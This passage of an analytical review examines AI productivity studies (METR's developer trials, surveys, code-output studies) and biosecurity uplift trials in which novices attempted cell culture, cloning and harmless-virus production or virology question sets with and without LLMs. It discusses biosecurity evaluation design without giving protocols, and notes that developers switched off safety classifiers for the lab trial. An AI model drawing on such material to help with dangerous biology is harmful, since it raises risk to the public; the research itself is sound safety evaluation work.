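Suppose a developer has four tasks in each arm and forecasts 100 minutes for every task. Without AI, the tasks in each arm would take 60, 80, 100 and 160 minutes, and AI would cut each time by 10%, so the average would be 100 minutes without AI and 90 with it. If the developer gives up on the 160-minute task in the no-AI arm, the average of the other three is 80 minutes, and AI appears to make the work take 12.5% longer. METR's adjustment for difficulty would not help, because the developer forecast the same time for the abandoned task as for the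 others.

Timing also became unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once. A developer may give an agent a job, work on something else for 40 minutes, then spend ten minutes checking the result. The job took 50 minutes on the clock but only ten minutes of the developer's attention. If developers log clock time for overlapping jobs, the total can exceed the hours they worked, which makes AI look slower than it was. If they log only attention, they leave out the time lost switching between jobs.

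Some developers said that the quality of their code, or how much documentation and testing they added, also differed. METR judged these problems less severe than the missing developers and tasks, and concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the true speedup.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) went further, claiming that the new data suggest recent models cause "material acceleration". That is a reasonable guess, but it depends heavily on conversations with participants and on assumptions about tasks that nobody timed.

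### Six ways to replace the trial

METR listed six other approaches, each with drawbacks of its own.

| Approach | What it would fix | What it would worsen or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people might accept working without AI | Higher cost per hour, and little room for long projects |
| Records of ordinary AI use | Nobody has to give up AI | No randomly assigned control arm |
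| Questionnaires | They are cheap and reach people who would refuse a trial | People misjudge how much AI helps them |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers cannot withhold tasks | The task may not resemble their real work |
| Tests of agents working alone | No participants needed | No measure of how much an agent helps a person |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less reason to withhold particular tasks | More people may refuse to join, and statistical power falls |

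METR had already tried one kind of record, transcripts of work done with AI. In a February post, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used Claude Code in January. An LLM estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time the staff had spent. The estimated time without AI was about 1.5 to 13 times as long.

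METR's *Notes* lists the method as a way to find an upper bound on productivity gains. Staff chose which tasks to give Claude Code, so the transcripts leave out work they expected it not to help with. The second trial had the opposite problem because it lacked the tasks that suited AI best.

### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a perfect measurement of time would not show how much more useful work people get done, because people change what they work on when AI makes some tasks faster. METR (2026) gives an example in a post on task substitution. Before AI, an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues review), at an hour each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but does not speed up documents. If the engineer still spends four hours on each activity, they now produce four documents and eight pull requests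 a day.

The size of the gain depends on which day's work METR uses for the comparison:

- **The old day's work** took eight hours before AI and takes six hours with it, a gain of 33%.
- **The new day's work** takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%.

The gain in value lies between the two if the engineer knows how much AI helps and divides the day sensibly. For example, if value is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7, or 41%. The range widens as AI improves. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one with it, the same calculation gives 67% for the old work, 124% for value and 200% for the new work.

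METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". Some of the tasks that developers held back may have been Cadillac tasks. In the invented example above, the three withheld tasks account for most of the time saved, but if the developer would not have done them without AI, that saving overstates AI's value. The second trial's estimates could therefore understate how much AI speeds developers up without understating its value by as much.

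### A survey that METR does not quite believe

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, asking separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. It published the results in May. The sample included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent reported that AI made their work three times as fast. For value, METR asked three questions, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI and how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would have to hire as replacements. The median answers to the three ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

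Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast a multiple of 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 estimate is a reason for caution, because METR was running its first trial that month and measured a slowdown.

METR gives several other reasons to distrust the answers:

- About 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual habits or strong views about AI.
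- Two of the value questions should have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not.
- METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the first trial, or they may have overcorrected.
- METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

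The median respondent also said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That is consistent with a large gain in value, but METR considers it weak evidence because the answers varied enormously and Claude estimated the salaries.

Anthropic employees gave more extreme self-reports in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence when it reviewed the company's internal data that autumn. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at nearly twice the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The review was not a trial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October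 2026* (2026).

### More code than finished software

Code output is easier to count than its value. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate what this meant for research output, assuming that researchers had spent half their time coding and that AI had not helped with the other half. Under those assumptions, a standard economic formula puts research output at 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times its earlier level.

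The estimated gain in research output is lower if AI writes longer code for the same purpose. Developers in METR's first trial seem to have written about 1.8 times as much code with AI, although this figure is very uncertain. That would reduce the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold and the gain to about 2. Kwa estimates a gain of around 2.5, and some METR colleagues disagree.

Two large studies from 2026 measured output closer to finished software. One, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), studied a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, so the paper compared the change in each developer's output after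 adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Its main estimate is that adopting AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been.

Nobody assigned AI at random, and the most productive developers had adopted it early. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The gain was about 44% in repositories created since 2022 but 12% in older ones, where it was not statistically significant. That is consistent with the slowdown METR had found in old projects.

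Because of the extra code, each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some reassurance about quality, but reversals would not reveal code that is merely hard to maintain.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched developers who had adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier and compared their later activity. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised, commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions that users can install) rose by only 30%.

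Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. If reviewers can check only 10 changes a day, an agent that writes 50 does not produce five times as much software. Across four app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. People may not want the extra apps, or they may not have found them yet.

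The comparison with a year earlier is less reliable than random assignment because people may adopt AI just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by matching on earlier activity and running the same analysis on tools without AI. A study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard supports the general pattern. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that they found 30% more code but no statistically significant increase in completed software, while average review time rose from about seven days to more than ten.

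### A pilot in which everyone has AI

METR returned to random assignment in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026. It randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. All participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script (code for further training an existing model) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

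Participants in this pilot kept access to AI and could not withhold favourite tasks. But the control arm used an older model, so the 1.8 measures the gain from a better model, not the gain over working by hand. METR could run such comparisons for each new generation and multiply the gains together, but the total would still be relative to Opus 4.6, and the pilot covers only one task. That task's outcome, the running time of a script, is also unusually easy to measure, and a speedup there may not carry over to research where people must first decide what is worth doing.

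## Active Site's laboratory trial with novices

Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial for Active Site in which 153 novices worked either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models of the day. The researchers gave everyone the same five tasks and supplied the participants' laptops and phones. This avoided a problem that had helped make METR's second trial unreliable, in which developers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without AI. The primary endpoint gave a null result, with four successes in the AI arm and five in the control arm.

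In Active Site's trial, scientists tested the cells, DNA and virus particles that participants had made, whereas RAND's judges had scored written plans. There had been few earlier laboratory studies of AI assistance, and most were very small or short.

### Five tasks and few instructions

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all, and attended 37 sessions on average. Their tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately (pipetting), keep human cells growing (cell culture), assemble pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), produce a harmless virus, and measure an amount of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA. The primary endpoint covered the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

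Hong and colleagues told participants the goal of each task but not how to reach it. Staff taught them laboratory safety but did not explain the equipment. Participants had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt a task as often as they liked and work on several at once, but only those who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the organisers blocked email and messaging so that nobody could get help from an expert. Participants were also not allowed to study the subject at home.

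Recruits could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About 81% were undergraduates, half studied a science related to biology, and another third studied a different technical subject. They probably had more scientific education than most people.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs before the random assignment, so both arms had the same training. The AI arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in August, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The companies had switched off the models' safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Refusals had frustrated many of RAND's teams, so switching off the classifiers removed one obstacle to measuring how much the models could help.

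### Blind scoring and a registered plan

The scientists who scored the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples, mixed the two arms' work together and took no part in the scoring. An independent statistician randomly assigned the participants using public random numbers from a US government agency, so that others could check the assignment. The participants knew their own arm, and disappointment at not getting AI could have affected how hard some of them worked.

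Hong and colleagues registered the full statistical plan after the trial had started, but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. On the second day, they lowered the score needed to move on from the pipetting task because so few participants had passed. After the last session, they cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach the original reliably. They also replaced the main statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.

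The team made these changes without knowing which arm they would favour, so it could not have picked them to help or hurt the AI arm.

### Four successes against five

| Task | AI arm (77 people) | Control arm (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
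| Molecular cloning | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |
| **All three core tasks** | **4 (5.2%)** | **5 (6.6%)** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** | **0.76** |

The p-values are one-sided, so they test only for a benefit from AI and cannot show that it harmed performance. One-sided p-values are about half those from the more common two-sided test. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would get at least four of the nine successes in about 76 of 100 such trials.

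AI users did better on four of the five tasks and worse on molecular cloning, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The task results look more favourable to AI than the primary endpoint does, because so few people finished the core sequence.

Active Site explains the low rate of finishing the sequence as the product of the success rates on each task. This holds only if success on one task is unrelated to success on another. Everyone who produced the virus had already succeeded at cell culture, so finishing the sequence meant succeeding at both cloning and virus production. If success at those two were unrelated, about two people in each arm would have managed both. Four did in one arm and five in the other, which suggests that a few capable people did well on several tasks. With so few finishers, the comparison between arms depends heavily on which arm each of them happened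 to join.

Two more successes in the AI arm would have changed the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, and three more would have made it 1.38, a success rate more than a third higher than the control arm's. Neither result would have been statistically significant. With five successes in the control arm, the AI arm needed 13 for the difference to be significant under the team's test.

Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that LLMs "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The data do not quite support this, because the interval includes increases that most people would call substantial.

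### Cell culture, counted two ways

Cell culture showed the strongest sign of uplift, but whether the result is statistically significant depends on which participants are counted. The main analysis includes all 153 people who were randomly assigned and counts dropouts as failures unless they had already succeeded. On that basis, 69% of the AI arm and 55% of the control arm succeeded (p = 0.059). The supporting analysis covers the 128 people with good attendance, 64 in each arm. Their success rates were 80% in the AI arm and 62.5% in the control arm (p = 0.025).

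The two analyses are closer than their p-values suggest, since the risk ratio rises only from 1.25 to 1.28. Excluding people with poor attendance removed 13 from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm. Only two of those removed from each arm had succeeded at cell culture, so the exclusions widened the gap between the arms.

The main analysis deserves more weight because attendance comes after random assignment, so AI could have affected who stayed. If AI helped struggling participants see early that they would fail, and some of them went home, counting only the people who stayed would make the AI arm look better than it was. The similar number of dropouts in the two arms suggests that this did not happen on a large scale, but only the full group keeps the balance that random assignment created.

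Even the result for good attenders is borderline, since its p-value would be about 0.05 on a two-sided test. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks because they regard each as a different skill. A simple correction would divide the threshold of 0.05 by four, giving 0.0125, and the result would miss it. Their reasoning is fair if the question is whether AI helps people grow cells, but it does not make the cell culture result good evidence that AI helps people build a virus.

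The AI arm was also quicker at cell culture, with half of its participants succeeding by day 31, compared with day 45 in the control arm. Averaged over the whole study, the AI arm succeeded about six days sooner (p = 0.02). People in the AI arm typically needed three attempts at cell culture instead of the control arm's four, and five attempts at pipetting instead of eight. Hong and colleagues found no such gain in speed for the core sequence or the other later tasks. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so a faster result on one may partly reflect what they chose to do first.

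### Progress through the intermediate steps

Counting only complete success ignores how far people got, so Hong and colleagues had registered a milestone short of full success for each task.

| Task | Reached the milestone with AI | Reached it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 75% | 64% |
| Molecular cloning | 29% | 24% |
| Virus production | 13% | 13% |
| RNA measurement | 18% | 9% |

None of these gaps is statistically significant. The virus production milestone is also a poor measure of partial progress. In the AI arm, 10 people reached it but 14 succeeded at the task, because the milestone and the final test measured different things.

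The milestones came late in each task, so Hong and colleagues also divided the four later tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI arm than of the control arm finished the step. The exception was the last step of molecular cloning. Active Site gives the count as 16 of 17, with the same exception. In a Bayesian model of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped people advance was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

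The 21 steps provide far fewer than 21 independent pieces of evidence. Anyone who completed the fifth step of a task had also completed the first four, so a small early lead can show up at every later step. Some early steps were also easy, such as starting the task or requesting any materials.

The step-by-step results do show that AI helped people get started. Hong and colleagues argue that this could matter even if AI users don't finish more tasks, because someone who gets further is more likely to succeed eventually. That may be true for a person with unlimited time. In molecular cloning, however, AI users led at every step until the last, and fewer of them finished than participants without AI.

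### Why the pooled estimate carries less weight

After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one Bayesian model. It estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this kind, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), although the ratio in the raw data was 0.79.

The model gives a different result because it uses 765 results, five from each participant, instead of nine successes. It treats the tasks as related, so a low ratio on one task moves towards the ratios on the others. It also estimates each participant's skill, which keeps a few unusually able people from distorting the comparison. Using more of the data is sensible when the main outcome is rare.

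The estimate is still weaker evidence than the registered result, because each extra analysis adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose AI has no effect, and a team runs its planned test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If that test finds no effect, the team runs a second, independent test with the same 5% chance. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95², or almost 10%. Nobody can calculate the real figure for an unplanned analysis, because nobody knows which other analyses the team would have tried if the data had looked different.

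Pooling also assumes that if AI helps with cell culture, that is some evidence that it helps with molecular cloning. This trial gives reason to doubt that assumption, because in the participants' chat logs, AI models gave usable instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong answers for cloning. If the effects differ that much, an average over tasks is a poor guide to the effect on any one task.

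Hong and colleagues labelled the estimate as post hoc, published their code, and tried three other versions of the model, which gave broadly similar pooled results. Active Site was less careful in its summary for general readers, which gives 0.69 to 2.4 as the best estimate of uplift right after the rates for the primary endpoint, without mentioning that the range comes from the post hoc model. The interval from the registered analysis extends much lower.

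The registered confidence interval and the pooled credible interval both have an upper limit of 2.62, so both make it unlikely that AI tripled success. The pooled analysis adds modest evidence of a benefit, but under its statistical model there is still about a one in seven chance that AI does not help on a typical task.

### How many people the trial needed

The trial was too small because the team had expected far more people to succeed. In its pilot simulations, the team assumed that 53% of the control arm would succeed at cell culture, 58.5% at molecular cloning and 42% at virus production. Multiplying the three gives 13%, but the team also assumed that people who succeeded at cell culture would be more likely to succeed at virus production, which raised the expected rate for the sequence to 18.8%. The actual rates were 55% for cell culture, but only 18% for cloning and 12% for virus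 production.

A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it. The 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-positive risk on a one-sided test, and the 1.282 corresponds to 90% power. The bracket measures how much the two rates vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the difference the trial aims to detect. Halving that difference therefore requires about four times as many people.

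For the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the sum is:

n = 8.57 × (0.188 × 0.812 + 0.404 × 0.596) ÷ 0.216² ≈ 72

This is close to the team's own figure of about 75.

The observed control rate was 6.58%, which is odds of about 0.070 to 1. Doubling the odds to 0.141 gives a success rate of 12.35%:

n = 8.57 × (0.0658 × 0.9342 + 0.1235 × 0.8765) ÷ 0.0577² ≈ 437

Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling, which would mean a success rate of about 17%. Reaching 90% power for a doubling would have required roughly 440 people per arm, or 880 in total, nearly six times as many as took part. The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post for METR (2026) by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial's paper.

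A trial can gain power without recruiting more people if it measures an outcome that about half the control arm achieves instead of one that almost nobody does. At the 55% success rate for cell culture, the same formula gives about 153 people per arm to detect a doubling of the odds, around a third of the number needed for the core sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to find out in advance how hard the tasks are, or a longer trial that gives people time to finish.

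However, an easier outcome would be less informative about the threat that motivated the trial, because someone who can grow cells but cannot assemble the DNA does not have a virus. The researchers had a good reason to choose a demanding endpoint, but it made their results less precise.

### How participants used the models

The AI arm averaged 23 prompts a day. Participants' total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). Two people left within 48 hours without opening the tools.

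Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image. A photograph of cells or equipment could help a model find out what went wrong with an experiment. The 40% figure may be too high because it covers only OpenAI's and Google's models. The records from Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all use, did not include uploaded files.

People who used the models more did not clearly do better. Hong and colleagues compared participants' use with their success at cell culture, the only later task with enough successes for the analysis. Heavier use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73), and uploading more images with 0.95 times the odds (interval 0.59 to 1.52).

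The trial randomly assigned access to AI but not how much participants used it, so these comparisons cannot show whether using it more would help. Participants whose experiments kept failing had more reason to ask for advice, which could hide a real benefit.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Even those with unlimited access to the best chatbots of mid-2025 kept returning to videos. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as keeping cells free of contamination or judging by eye whether they are healthy, are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. The comparison is slightly unfair to AI, because participants could divide their votes among several models while YouTube has no close rival.

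Between the second and eighth weeks of the study, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less confident that it was helping. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI users were probably disappointed with the models and not with the tasks in general. Developers in METR's trial, by contrast, still believed that AI helped them although it slowed them down, perhaps because an extra 20 minutes on a programming task is easier to overlook than a failed laboratory experiment.

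Hong and colleagues found no group that gained much more from AI than others. Previous experience with biology or LLMs did not clearly change its effect. Scores on a test of reasoning with shapes and patterns did predict success at cell culture, with each standard deviation increase associated with 1.91 times the odds of success (p = 0.003). Only 127 participants took the test, and they took it at the end of the study, which makes this weaker evidence than a test taken at the start.

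### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

One explanation for the null result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which no chatbot can supply. Another is that the chatbots gave bad advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the study, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

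In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and RAND, looked for evidence of this in the participants' chat logs and laboratory notebooks. They studied a part of the cloning task that people could do entirely at a computer, choosing the right components from a supplied list. A good model should be able to help with that regardless of the user's manual skill.

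The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people in the AI arm as choosing correctly. Many of them, however, had requested several components, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the notebooks to see what people actually used in their last attempt:

| Stage of the cloning task, AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right components | 33 |
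| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded at the task | 12 |

Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, whatever their laboratory skills. Of the 29 with a workable approach, 12 succeeded (41%). If 56 people had made the right choice and 12 had succeeded, nearly four in five would have failed at the hands-on work.

This weakens the claim that hands-on skill was the main barrier, at least for cloning. It does not show that AI made things worse, because the counts come from the AI arm alone, and Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. People with only the internet may have made just as many mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues also acknowledge that those who chose wrongly might have failed in the laboratory anyway.

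Most importantly, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models made and cope better with badly worded questions. They infer that a future trial could find greater uplift. That is plausible, but this trial showed that better test answers do not necessarily make novices more successful.

### What the result does not cover

Hong and colleagues list several limits, some of which made the trial easier than the real task. The organisers supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which someone acting alone would have to obtain. They also simplified the cloning task, and participants did the tasks as separate exercises. A novice who succeeded at all three core tasks might therefore still be unable to make a virus from start to finish.

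Other limits could have hidden a benefit from AI. Eight weeks may be too short, and a four-hour course is little preparation for getting good answers from a model. METR adds in its post that other people may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful, so a trial run soon after a model's release may understate what it can eventually do. Hong and colleagues say their result should not be used to estimate the worst that the most advanced AI could enable.

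The single-task results compare the arms fairly, but they also cannot separate the help AI gave on one task from the help it gave on an earlier one. Participants decided which tasks to attempt and when, and the organisers released some tasks later than others. AI could have affected the number of successes at virus production just by getting more people through cell culture, which was a prerequisite.

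The trial also covers only novices who do the physical work alone. *From Protocol to Pipette* describes a different danger, in which a novice designs an experiment with AI and trained staff or robots in a commercial laboratory carry it out. The hands-on difficulties that slowed Hong's participants would then matter much less. The trial was not designed to test experts either. Righetti expects studies of experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

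### No repeat with 2026 models yet

No one appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study as AI changes, and that the method could also be used with people who have more training, such as PhD students.

Righetti argues in the METR post that such trials should run about every six months. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. This trial, however, took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and four leading models came out during its eight weeks. He proposes that companies keep using quick benchmarks for each release, with regular trials to check whether those benchmarks still predict what people can do. He acknowledges that the plan makes sense only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release. It would not work for open-weight models, which anyone can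 download and keep.

A repeat would be easier to interpret than the original, because researchers now know roughly how well novices do without AI. Righetti gives an uplift of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the overall assessment. By the approximation above, if the control arm again succeeded about 6.6% of the time, a trial of the same size would have roughly an 85% chance of detecting an uplift that large, but would probably still miss a doubling of the success rate.

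The closest thing to new evidence is a small exercise in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection, an AI developer, compared two groups of novices who planned the reconstruction of a virus, one using its own model, Beam, and the other using a rival model, Kimi K3. The exercise involved no laboratory work, and because both groups had AI, it measured the difference between the two models, not how much AI helps compared with the internet alone. Reflection says the result is not statistically significant and that its own laboratory trials are at an early stage. One person in the Kimi group earned about 85% of that group's combined score.

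## A computer-based biology trial that found large uplift

On February 26, 2026, eight days after Active Site reported its null result, Zhang and colleagues published a second biology trial, which found a large uplift. In it, 57 novices worked at a computer on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, some with only the internet and others also with several leading LLMs. Those with LLMs were more than three times as accurate. Both studies used models from around mid-2025, so newer models are unlikely to explain the difference between their results.

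### Ten generalists and 47 programmers

Ten people answered the six sets of written questions. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, and none had a biology degree. They alternated between working with and without LLMs, so the analysis could compare the same people in both conditions, much as METR did with its developers. However, something a person learned from a model on one question could help them on a later question without it, which would make the measured uplift too small.

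The other 47 people had scientific or technical backgrounds and did two sets of coding tasks. Each stayed in one arm of the trial. Scale AI paid these 47 people $50 an hour and the other ten $28 an hour.

Some of these novices had relevant experience. According to Scale Labs, the company's research group, some participants in both arms had already tested LLMs or written prompts for them. One person in the control arm mentioned drawing on past laboratory work.

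Participants could spend up to 90 minutes on each question in four of the sets, and up to 13 hours on the longest task. Every 30 minutes they gave their best answer so far and rated their confidence in it. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint. They timed themselves and were trusted to follow the rules, whereas Active Site blocked AI tools on its network. Secret AI use in the control arm would have made the uplift look smaller than it was.

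People in the LLM arm could switch between models. They sent a third of their messages to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they also mentioned Claude and OpenAI's o4-mini in their notes. They used Deep Research, a Gemini feature that searches the web and writes a report, on 37.5% of tasks.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

The LLM arm did better on seven of the eight sets. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

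| Task set | Internet only | Internet and LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, best of three coding tasks | 0.167 | 0.778 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | 0.9 |

On the other two ABC-Bench tasks, the LLM arm did clearly better on one, and neither arm scored at all on the other.

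Across all the sets, Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which is larger here than the ratio of the two success rates. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The control arm's adjusted accuracy was about 5%, so its odds were 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219, or 18%, about three and a half times the control arm's. The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%, so the uplift is large even at the low end, but novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong.

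Participants were often wrong without realising it. When they said they were 100% confident, those in the LLM arm were right about 45% of the time and those in the control arm about 35% of the time.

The exception was Long-Form Virology, the 13-hour, multi-stage task. The organisers gave everyone the key research paper, so the control arm did not have to find it. Zhang and colleagues think this removed most of the advantage of having an LLM, which is plausible but untested.

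### Experts and models working alone

The researchers also had scores on four of the sets from biology experts who used only the internet. Novices with LLMs outscored these experts on three of the four, including the virology test (0.277 against 0.222) and the human pathogen test (0.413 against 0.310). The experts scored higher on the molecular biology test, with 0.325 against 0.253.

These comparisons do not show that LLMs turned novices into experts, because the experts had no LLMs and the novices may have mostly passed on what the models told them. On the human pathogen test, the novices scored 0.413 and the models alone averaged 0.411. One participant wrote that they had found answers more than learned the underlying principles.

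On most sets where the researchers tested models alone, the best model beat the novices who used models. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical biology research skills, models alone scored 0.605 and novices with LLMs scored 0.422. The gap suggests that novices sometimes rejected good answers. According to an LLM that labelled their notes, 83% of the LLM arm's entries mentioned checking a model's output, and 52% expressed doubt about which model to believe. Checking is usually sensible, but a person who cannot judge the subject may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

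Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception, but that set had only 18 questions. The novices averaged the equivalent of five correct answers and the best model 3.8, so the novices led by about one question.

The novices also beat the average model on Long-Form Virology, but that comparison was uneven. Two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts, and the organisers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions for people, so they marked people and models on different criteria.

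### How both results can be right

*From Protocol to Pipette* attributes the two studies' different results to what they measured. Zhang's participants had to find and reason about information, and a right answer counted as success. Hong's had to carry out experiments in a laboratory, where a right answer was only the first step. On this reading, AI is removing the mental barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones.

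The studies also measured success differently. An average score rises with every right answer, while one mistake can make an experiment fail. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting each of an experiment's five steps right. The average score is 50%, and the chance of getting all five right is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If an LLM raises the chance to 75% on four of the steps but gives misleading advice that lowers it to 10% on the fifth, the average score rises to 62%, but the chance of finishing is 0.75⁴ × 0.10, which is still about 3%. The laboratory trial's cloning task was somewhat similar, since AI users led at every step until the last.

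Time and feedback probably narrowed the gap in the laboratory too. Novices there had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and they could see that something was wrong when their cells died. More than half of those without AI eventually succeeded at cell culture. In the computer-based trial, the control arm's scores hardly improved as a task went on.

The trials also differed in statistical power. The six question sets contained 206 questions, and usually two people answered each one, apparently in each arm. That gives nearly 400 answers per arm, but from only ten people. In the laboratory, just nine people finished the core sequence.

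However, low power cannot explain the whole disagreement. The laboratory trial's odds ratio for the core sequence was 0.78, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 3.0, which excludes 4.16. If LLMs had multiplied the odds of success equally in both studies, chance would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time, so the uplift was probably smaller in the laboratory.

### Do the computer scores predict laboratory success?

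The ideal test would give the same novices both the written questions and the laboratory work, but neither study did this. The nearest substitute is to pair each laboratory task with the computer task closest to it in subject. The pairs match only loosely. The human pathogen test, for example, covers much more than cell culture.

| Laboratory task | Ratio in the laboratory (95% confidence interval) | Closest computer task | Ratio on the computer |
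|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 4.0 |
| Molecular cloning | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | Best ABC-Bench coding task | 4.7 |
| Virus production | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | Virology Capabilities Test | 5.4 |
| All three core tasks | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Long-Form Virology | 0.9 |

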